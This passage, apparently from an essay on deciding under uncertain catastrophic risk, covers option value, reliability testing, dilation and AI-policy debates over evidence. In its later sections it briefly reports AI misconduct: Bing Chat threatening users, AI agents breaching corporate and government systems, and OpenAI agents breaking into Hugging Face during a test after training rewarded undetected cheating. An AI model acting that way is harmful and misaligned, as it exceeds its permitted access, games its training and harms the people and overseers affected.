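The risk during the wait also matters. In the second case, waiting is better as long as it loses less than 38% of the benefit, a loss that would take nearly four years if the risk were spread evenly over the decade. In the first case, a delay of more than about eight days is too long. If most of the risk comes soon after the technology's launch, even a short study can lose most of the benefit.

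Real studies are also less informative than this one. If the study could be wrong, with the same probability whichever value is true, it would have to be right at least 77% of the time to justify the wait in the second case.

Finally, the agency may be able to buy the expensive safeguard now, run the study anyway, and cancel the purchase if the result is low. If cancelling recovered at least 4.9 of the 10, buying now would be at least as good as waiting.

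### Irreversible costs and irreversible harm

Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea of quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In Arrow and Fisher's example, a developer can preserve a wilderness now and still build on it later, but can't restore it after building. The prospect of learning more therefore makes preserving it for now more valuable.

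In the agency's second case, waiting is worth 5 with the study but only 0.2 without it, because the agency would eventually pay 10 for an expected saving of 10.2. The quasi-option value is the difference, 4.8. The agency's net gain from waiting is smaller, 2.25, because buying now would be worth 2.75. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, draws the same distinction between quasi-option value, which is the value of learning for someone who has waited, and the option value used in investment theory, which is the net value of waiting.

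The agency might be able to buy a small safeguard now and extend it later. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some results about quasi-option value change when a developer can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing, so those results might also change for the agency.

Irreversibility can favour either waiting or acting now. Sunk costs, such as spending on a fishing fleet that has no other use, favour waiting, because the money can't be recovered if the danger proves small. Irreversible harm favours acting now, because a later discovery that the danger was large can't undo the damage. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, argues that climate policy has to balance the two. In a 1992 model by the economist Charles Kolstad, pollution never disappears, and faster learning leads to lower initial emissions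 when the policy involves no sunk costs. The prospect of better information is then a reason for more caution now, since a government can relax a limit later but can't remove the pollution.

The agency's loss of 10,000 should already account for the catastrophe being permanent, so the analysts shouldn't count that again as a reason to act. Irreversibility matters to the timing because it determines what the agency can still do with the study's answer. Suppose that after two years the technology has spread so widely that the safeguard would remove only 20% of the remaining risk. Even at the high probability, it would then save 8 and cost 10. The agency wouldn't buy it whatever the study found, so waiting would be worth nothing even though the study's answer would be perfect.

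### What an empty record can show

A study that reveals the true probability is convenient for an example, but it can't simply consist of watching for catastrophes. If an event has a probability p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. This rule roughly reproduces the earlier limit of 3.6% a year for nuclear war. Showing that a risk is no more than one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 event-free years.

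The agency's two values are equally hard to tell apart by waiting. If the high value starts with a 50% chance of being correct, two years without a catastrophe would lower that chance only to 49.98%. Lowering it to 10% would take about 4,500 years without one. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the high value, but it would come too late to help.

Pooling data can shorten the wait. A thousand dams observed for 30 years supply 30,000 dam-years of data, provided that the dams are similar and don't all fail from the same cause. Pooling isn't possible for risks to the whole world, but splitting the forecast into steps often helps. To keep the risk of catastrophe below 0.1%, the agency needs containment to fail no more than 1.3% of the time. About 225 realistic drills without a failure would show this at the 95% level. The current containment failed three drills in twenty, so the agency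 would need a better system before running them.

### Testing software for very rare failures

Software engineers have faced this problem for decades. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

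They suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer began with no knowledge of that rate. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the engineers had no strong beliefs about its reliability beforehand, there is an even chance that it will run for another t₀ hours without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, they would have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Engineers who start with strong beliefs that the system is reliable need less testing, but their conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. To conclude after a thousand hours of testing that the system has an even chance of running for a million, they must essentially have believed in the million before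 the test began.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. In one command-and-control system, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times that average.

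A good track record with similar products doesn't provide enough confidence either. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with failure-free tests increases confidence, but often by far less than the most critical systems need.

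*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) looks back at the earlier work and concludes that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate very long tests, but engineers then had to ask whether the test equipment itself was trustworthy. The paper also denies that the earlier work set a universal numerical limit, since what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence. If nobody can demonstrate the required safety in advance, the choices it describes are to use the system with limited confidence, not to use it, or to openly accept a less strict requirement as a political decision.

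### Conservative Bayesian inference

One response is conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some value. These beliefs define a credal set. The assessor updates every distribution in the set on the test results and reports the worst answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive this worst case for the chance that a program will run without failure in future. They describe the method as a special case of gamma-maximin with two choices, accepting or rejecting the software.

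Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and has no view about where the other 10% of the probability lies. Before any tests, the lowest possible chance of 1,000 failure-free uses is about 89%. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the lowest possible chance of another 1,000 failure-free uses is about 96%. An observer who started with no knowledge would put the chance at 50% after the same tests. In the worst case, the remaining 10% lies on a failure rate of about one in 1,400, which is low enough for the program to have had a good chance of passing the tests and high enough to make a failure in the next 1,000 uses a serious risk.

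The 96% assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a safety system for a nuclear power plant and found that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic. A long series of successes may just mean that all the tests were easy, or that a fault in the test generator prevents it from producing the dangerous inputs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds, oddly, that a few failures can help increase confidence in the long run, presumably because they show that the tests can find faults.

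An analyst who claims to know nothing at all can't expect to learn much by waiting for more data, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls belief inertia. If the agency's probability for the high value could be anything from 0 to 1, it could still be anything from 0 to 1 after an imperfect study. If the range started at 0.1 to 0.9, a study with 80% accuracy that pointed to the high value would move it to about 0.31 to 0.97.

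Researchers have applied the method to self-driving cars. A RAND study had used classical statistics to calculate how many miles the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how assessors can combine limited prior knowledge with evidence from the miles driven. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) acknowledges that this doesn't solve every problem of extreme reliability, and recommends adding simpler safety systems that engineers can verify separately.

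A company can also deploy in stages instead of waiting or deploying fully. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for autonomous vehicles, called "confidence bootstrapping". The early stages limit the risk, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger conservative prediction. This works well when an early failure would be a single crash, but it is much less useful when the first failure could be the catastrophe itself.

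### When nobody would be left to count

The 3/n rule assumes that somebody would have recorded the event if it had happened, which isn't true of human extinction.

If 1,000 planets each have a 1% chance of extinction per century and another 1,000 each have a 20% chance, then after ten centuries people will survive on about 904 of the safer planets and 107 of the more dangerous ones. Historians on every surviving planet will find the same record of ten centuries without an extinction.

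People disagree about what a historian should conclude from their planet's survival. About 89% of the surviving planets are the safer kind, so survival seems to be evidence of safety. But any historian would find no extinction in the record, on either kind of planet, so the record may not be evidence of safety. An analyst who can't settle this shouldn't use past survival alone to lower the upper end of a probability range for extinction.

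It is better to look for evidence that people could have observed whichever way it turned out, such as the survival of the dense stars in the collider argument. The problem is also much smaller for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, since most people would survive to record it. A milder version can still affect ordinary accident statistics. If companies close after a disaster, a survey of those still operating will make the industry look too safe.

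### Near misses and smaller losses

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, and people survive to report them. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is roughly the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that a given near miss becomes a catastrophe.

Counting near misses narrows the forecast only if something else, such as tests of the remaining barriers, limits the chance that a near miss escalates. Suppose an industry has had 50 near misses in ten years and no catastrophe. The rate is five near misses a year, and the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the chance of escalation at 3/50, or 6%. Multiplying these gives an upper bound of 30% a year, the same as for ten years with no catastrophes and no near misses, because the number of near misses cancels out.

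Near misses are more useful for detecting change. If they rise from five a year to fifteen, the agency can see within a year or two that something has become more dangerous, and it can investigate before a catastrophe happens.

Analysts can also study how close a simulation comes to disaster. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents in Complex Systems* (Romani de Oliveira and Musiak, 2018) models an airliner descending between two mountains with a faulty altitude reading. Normally the airliner clears the ground by at least 1,354 feet. The program searches for combinations of altitude error and pilot reaction time that reduce the clearance to zero, then calculates the risk from their probabilities. This makes very rare accidents practical to study, because the program doesn't have to simulate random flights until one crashes. But the estimate depends on the assumed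 distributions, such as one with an average reaction time of 30 seconds, which the researchers chose only for illustration.

We can also gather evidence about AI risk by checking forecasts of smaller losses. AIRO forecasts harms at several levels of severity, and Harford notes that people can observe the smaller ones, which may tell us something about the larger ones. If its models give a high probability to an AI accident killing a thousand people by 2030, we can check that forecast in a few years. Repeated errors would be a reason to distrust the same models' forecasts of larger disasters. Success would be weaker evidence in their favor, because a model might forecast ordinary accidents well and still be wrong about the probability of a loss of control.

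Extrapolating from the size of past losses is riskier. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, or 820,000 times a death toll of a thousand. If the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls in proportion to the toll, about one in 820,000 accidents that kill at least a thousand people would kill a tenth of humanity. If the chance falls with the square root of the toll, about one in 900 would. Data on twenty accidents would narrow this range, but an estimate that was off by one standard error could still change the answer by a factor of roughly five to twenty. The pattern might also not hold for death tolls far larger than any recorded.

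According to Harvard Gazette, AI agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. Records of such incidents could support a forecast of further breaches. They are much less useful for estimating the chance that a breach leads to mass deaths, which the larger forecast lacks.

Forecasters can try to identify the most useful observations in advance. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk, and arranged them in simplified Bayesian networks. Suppose a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and the probability of catastrophe is 4% if it appears and 0.5% if it doesn't, so the current forecast is 1.2%. The sign is informative, but it has value for a decision only if the threshold for acting lies between 0.5% and 4%.

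AIRO could help here because it also asks for conditional forecasts, such as how the risks would change if AI advanced faster than expected. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that earlier AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. Experts expected gradual improvement, and the institute was preparing a better test.

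### When learning widens the range

With imprecise probabilities, new information can widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with an example from Roger White, in which you know nothing about some claim. A friend who knows whether it is true writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, then paints over the markings that show which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "yes" facing up.

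Before you looked, the probability of heads was 0.5. Now the coin shows heads only if the claim is true, and your probability for the claim runs from 0 to 1, so your probability for heads does too. If "no" had landed facing up, the range would have widened in the same way.

This can make information harmful under a worst-case rule. Suppose you can win $15 on heads and lose $10 on tails. Before looking, you accept the bet because its expected value is $2.50. After looking, its worst expected value is −$10, so under gamma-maximin you refuse. You would refuse whichever side lands facing up, so by your original standard you would do better to bet without looking, and you would pay up to $2.50 to avoid seeing the coin.

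I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, information has positive expected value for people with exact probabilities. Dilation undermines this result for people with imprecise probabilities, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bradley and Steele have partly restored it. Some philosophers think the coin example is merely confusing, since it asks people to reason from the fact that two statements are either both true or both false. Others defend the wide range, arguing that each member of the credal committee has updated correctly and that the members now disagree about what the coin shows.

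The agency could face the same problem. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.005, and the hazard is equally likely to be of type A or type B. The safeguard costs 10 and prevents any catastrophe from one type, but nobody knows which. It therefore has a 50% chance of working and saves an expected 25, for a net gain of 15. Then a free study shows that the hazard is type A. The probability that the safeguard works now ranges from 0 to 1, so an agency using gamma-maximin refuses to buy it. The agency would also have refused if the study had shown type B.

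An agency using minimax regret would still buy, because its regret could reach only 10 if it buys but 40 if it does nothing. An agency that prefers gamma-maximin could avoid the loss by committing to the purchase before the study, or by also finding out which type the safeguard prevents. With both facts, it would buy only when the safeguard works, for an expected net gain of 20. By its original standard, the agency is 15 worse off if it learns only the first fact and 5 better off if it learns both.

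## Arguments that evidence must come before action

Comparing the value of a study with the harm from delay sometimes favours waiting, as it did for the agency's expensive safeguard. Some people take the stronger view that governments should not take costly action against an unprecedented danger until they have good evidence for it. Their argument has three premises:

- A government that imposes costs on people must be able to justify those costs to them.
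- Nobody can justify a probability for an unprecedented event, because there are no similar cases to count and no tested model to calculate from.
- Good evidence will arrive in time to act on it.

If all three are true, costly action should wait, but few people defend all three. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who want evidence before action on AI. Several come from the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of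 ordinary computer systems.

The conclusion that evidence must come before action follows only if the evidence will arrive in time, and none of these statements includes that premise. Newsom even said that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. If the evidence will arrive too late, a government has to choose without it, and doing nothing is one of the choices.

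### Justifying the cost

The most detailed defence of the other two premises is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They wrote it in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, when forecasts of extinction were in the news.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. If a government banned companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, the people who benefit from open models would lose those benefits for the sake of protection against a speculative danger. Narayanan and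 Kapoor don't object to companies or academics using the same forecasts.

The principle is reasonable, but it also applies to inaction. If the agency in the invented example does nothing, it exposes people to a risk that they might also reasonably refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on one side, and leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk, because the people who want restrictions rely on high estimates. This seems fairer for a ban than for a purchase like the agency's safeguard, which costs public money but doesn't restrict anyone.

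### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by appealing to personal judgement.

Induction starts from a reference class of past cases, such as an insurer's records of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the estimates might differ by only about 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main uncertainties are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, and that we can't learn either from these cases.

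Deduction starts from a model of how the world works. In their example, taken from a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes gives the exact probability of catching a suspect. He can do this because he knows that the suspect is searching six busts for a hidden jewel, but not which one contains it.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow an exception for asteroids, where scientists can combine past observations with physics. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any observed would occur. Scientists use data from nuclear tests and some assumptions from physics to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI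 would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions much weaker, and the calculation doesn't address loss of control.

A reader of the essay pointed out another difference. We can define the risk from asteroids as the risk if nobody tries to deflect one, and the risk from climate change as the risk if emissions continue as usual. AI has no obvious baseline like these, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product people will buy. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. A less drastic response is to forecast the risk separately for different policies.

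The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they cite the fact that forecasters disagree by factors of a hundred or more. In their view, forecasters who rely on judgement still need past cases or a model, but don't have to explain which they used.

### Can a track record replace an explanation?

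Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that earlier successes justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain an estimate. For example, a record of predicting many elections correctly gives us no reason to believe a forecaster who announces that aliens will land next year.

They also argue that we can't tell from scores whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher.

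These numbers are so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, which makes it hard to tell skill from luck. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with either score, and roughly 1,000 would be enough if all the questions concerned independent events with probabilities below 1%. So people who exaggerate rare risks can be identified, though it takes a lot of questions. The harder problem is that someone who forecasts a thousand ordinary rare events well may still be wrong about AI.

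Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI extinction are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to go higher. More precisely, they say in a note, such rules reward a forecaster for reporting the mean of a wide range of beliefs, even if the median better matches what we would call the forecaster's true belief. Reporting the mean doesn't distort a decision, because the expected loss depends on the mean.

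*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold people accountable, since we can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They support forecasts of milestones, such as effects on employment, as long as the outcome is clearly defined. In the preface to the reissued essay, they say that giving numbers is generally good. They also mention there that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI. They object only to forecasts of existential risk from AI, which no validated model supports.

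### Rejecting the numbers without waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, adopt policies that suit a range of possible estimates of the risk, and respond faster to new evidence. In their view, the policies should be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

This resembles robustness analysis but applies a much stricter test. A smoke alarm would fail it, because an alarm is a waste of money in a house that can't burn down. The agency's safeguard would also fail if the catastrophe would cost 10,000, even though the agency could lose far more by going without the safeguard than by buying it. A reader of the essay made a similar objection, asking why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

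The same reader questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. If the evidence can't support a probability of catastrophe, it is hard to see how it could support a confident view of which policies raise that probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions depends heavily on the claim, which they promised to defend in a later essay.

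AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* goes further towards early action. It agrees that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes, and its main example is pandemics. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out.

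Narayanan and Kapoor support acting before a disaster when they see a well-supported route to it, as they do for pandemics and large cyberattacks. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a similar position. It dismisses the headline probabilities of AI doom but accepts that AI brings real risks, and it calls for examining the routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers. People who split a forecast into steps already do much of this.

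### Does a range meet the demand for justification?

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain clearly what process they used and what evidence they considered. A range with its assumptions shown meets this request better than a single number. It can also justify a decision to people who disagree about the risk. If the catastrophe would cost 100,000, the agency can tell its most sceptical analyst that the safeguard is worth buying even on that analyst's own figures.

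But somebody also has to judge where to put both ends of the range, and if the evidence doesn't support them, they are as unjustified as a single number would be. The agency's analysts chose 0.05 to 0.30 for the chance that they had missed a pathway. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong itself, so they would presumably call these figures guesses too.

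The agency can check how much its decision depends on the ends of the range. If the catastrophe would cost 100,000, the agency should still buy even if the lower end is almost five times too high. If it would cost 50, raising the upper end by little more than a ninth would put the threshold inside the range. The case for doing nothing then depends on a figure that nobody can defend so precisely, so the range meets the demand for justification only when the loss is larger.

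A range of probabilities also doesn't help when the possible loss is treated as unlimited. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment makes even a tiny chance of God's existence decisive. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, the probability needed to justify action is close to zero, and any range will be above it. The decision then depends entirely on a contested view of how much future people count, which officials would have to justify to the public separately.

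### Will the evidence arrive in time?

Evidence about some dangers, such as traffic accidents, soon accumulates while a government waits. Casper and colleagues argue that AI is different because the evidence depends on who produces it and what they choose to study.

Companies decide what to disclose. After users found in February 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies may also avoid writing down dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against putting them in writing, because an opposing lawyer could later use the documents in court.

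Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can readily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the subtler biases that remain are harder to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests for harmless behaviour in AI mostly measured a model's general capability. They also cite a finding that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

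Dangers without precedent produce the least evidence. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers dismiss safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues establish that these biases make a lack of reported problems weak evidence of safety, but the biases don't show that AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe biases in the opposite direction, among people who study AI safety because they already fear AI. Suppose a type of system has a 50% chance of having a serious defect, and a company that found the defect would publish it only 30% of the time. If the company is certain to find any such defect and reports none, the chance of a defect falls only to 41%. If the law raised the rate of publication to 90%, the same lack of reports would lower the chance to 9%.

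Even when evidence arrives, people may disagree about what it means. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Many people saw the attack as a warning about systems that act against instructions. Breakthrough Journal replies that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards, that earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that the agents faced impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment.

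Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, find the same problem in forecasts of when AI will match humans at most work. People with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They consider the possibility that the field lacks shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone might not end the disputes. They conclude that waiting for consensus "is not viable", because the disagreement may last until events settle it. (Language models drafted most of the review, under the direction of human researchers who checked the facts.) Governments could act on good evidence without consensus, but they would then have to decide whose reading of it to accept.

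### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

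These cases show that people can exploit a demand for evidence and that giving in to it can do great harm. They are less useful for judging whether a new warning is correct, because we remember tobacco and climate change for warnings that were right, and unfounded warnings are easier to forget. Researchers could also count deaths among smokers and measure temperatures, so the case for action became stronger each year. If the first clear evidence of a danger would be the catastrophe itself, waiting would not strengthen the case in this way.

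Casper and colleagues also apply this suspicion to a current proposal. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued that policies committing a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues say that five of the 17 had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument closely, but it doesn't refute it. This argument is also more moderate than the tobacco industry's, because Bommasani and colleagues apply the high standard only to such policies and also call for testing and incident reports.

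### The swine flu programme of 1976

Early action on thin evidence can go wrong too. In 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Sencer and Millar (2006), two of the officials responsible for what followed, describe it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers. In two earlier cases, in 1974 and 1975, the virus had not spread beyond family members who had been in contact with pigs.

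Within weeks, officials had proposed vaccinating every American and asking Congress for $134 million. The pandemic never came, and according to Klein, who wrote about the episode for the History channel, nobody reported a case outside the Fort Dix cluster. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after some of the 45 million people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* reports about 450 cases and cites an official estimate of roughly one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* gives a reported total of 25 deaths.

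The programme also damaged trust. The government had agreed to protect the vaccine's manufacturers from legal claims, and CDC's *1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* says this made people suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. Officials were still reassuring the public about the episode during the 2009 flu pandemic.

The bad result doesn't prove that preparing was a mistake. Suppose the vaccine would have saved 50,000 lives in a severe pandemic. If we count only deaths, accepting 25 deaths would be justified if the chance of such a pandemic was above 1 in 2,000. Officials who knew of an outbreak among 200 soldiers could reasonably have thought the chance was higher.

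Vaccinating millions of people while no new cases were appearing is harder to defend. The government could have produced and stored the vaccine, then started injections if a second outbreak occurred. The risk of waiting was that flu might spread faster than a vaccination campaign could. But waiting would have let the government take the cheap and mostly reversible step of stockpiling without committing to injections, which nobody could undo. This kind of plan is meant to avoid both spending too little on preparation, as governments did before 2019, and acting too broadly, as the American government did in 1976.

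### Policies that produce evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma" over AI. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some policies reduce this conflict by making evidence available sooner.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how developers work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which helps to supply the missing knowledge.

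They propose 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and require developers to register their most advanced systems. Developers would have to document each system's intended uses, the computing power behind it, their security measures and any procedure for shutting it down. They would also have to assess the risks, pay for an independent assessment, publish a plan for reducing the risks, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. Other goals include protecting whistleblowers, labelling AI-generated content, and letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a national institute.

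Bommasani and several of his co-authors have since moved closer to this position. They want policy to follow evidence and also speed up its production, through testing before release, wider disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms and legal protection for independent researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that governments build systems for reporting by AI developers. Researchers who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore agree on these policies. Adoption has been slow, though. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks but only a few jurisdictions have begun to make such requirements law.

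Casper and colleagues think the main burden of registration would be some unnecessary paperwork, which they call practically negligible. That may be true of registration alone, but it seems too optimistic for all 15 goals together. Sarma and colleagues warn that compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and that nobody can count the research that rules discourage. Casper and colleagues also address the concern that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence.

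A duty to report known dangers could also give companies a reason not to look for them. Requiring companies to carry out risk assessments makes it harder for them to avoid looking. Letting courts compare companies' records also helps, because it makes it easier to identify a company that looked less carefully than its competitors.

### Measures that take effect when a test finds something

A government can also decide in advance what it will do if a particular finding appears. Transformer describes the basic form of these "if-then commitments": if an AI system has a certain capability, then certain protections must be in place. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, its developer might have to show that determined users can't obtain that advice and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model. If no model ever has the capability,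 the developer pays only for planning and testing. People who disagree about the probability can accept the same rule because each expects it to require the protections only if the danger is real.

The main reason to set such rules early is that legislation can be slow. Transformer suggests that it might take another 24 months after a system crosses the threshold. If confirming the finding takes three months and installing the protections takes six, a government that starts writing the law after the finding needs 33 months in total, while one with the law already in place needs nine.

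Transformer favours legally requiring companies to write their own commitments and keep to them, because competition may lead companies to ignore voluntary promises. It argues that governments don't yet know enough to write the commitments themselves. However, companies could choose triggers that will never apply to them, so someone independent would need to review their choices.

Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and many other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any one of them. They argue that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people dispute their importance once a system crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They recommend treating triggers as reasons to reconsider a policy. For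 instance, if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or carried out more than half of AI research, governments should revise any plans that assume slow progress.

The review also matches the trigger for action to the type of harm. Security measures should take effect when a system first shows a dangerous capability, before its commercial release. Help for workers can wait for observed job losses, although governments need to build the system for delivering it before then.

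| Policy | Cost if the danger is small | Benefit if the danger is real | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Paperwork, which is hardest on small firms | Outsiders learn what companies already know | Companies may avoid looking for problems |
| Monitoring | Staff and access for independent testers | Governments can see the risk changing | Testers may measure the wrong things |
| Measures triggered by findings | Planning and regular testing | Protection starts without a new political debate | The trigger may be badly chosen or come too late |

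These policies work best together, since a trigger is useless if nobody measures what should set it off. A government could also reduce the harm from a badly chosen trigger by making the response temporary. The protection would start automatically and end after a year unless officials renewed it, so a false alarm would lead to one year of unnecessary protection.

None of the three helps much if the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, or if the warning comes too late for a response. Sarma and colleagues admit that under the shortest forecasts, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. The government then has to decide on costly protection with the evidence it already has.
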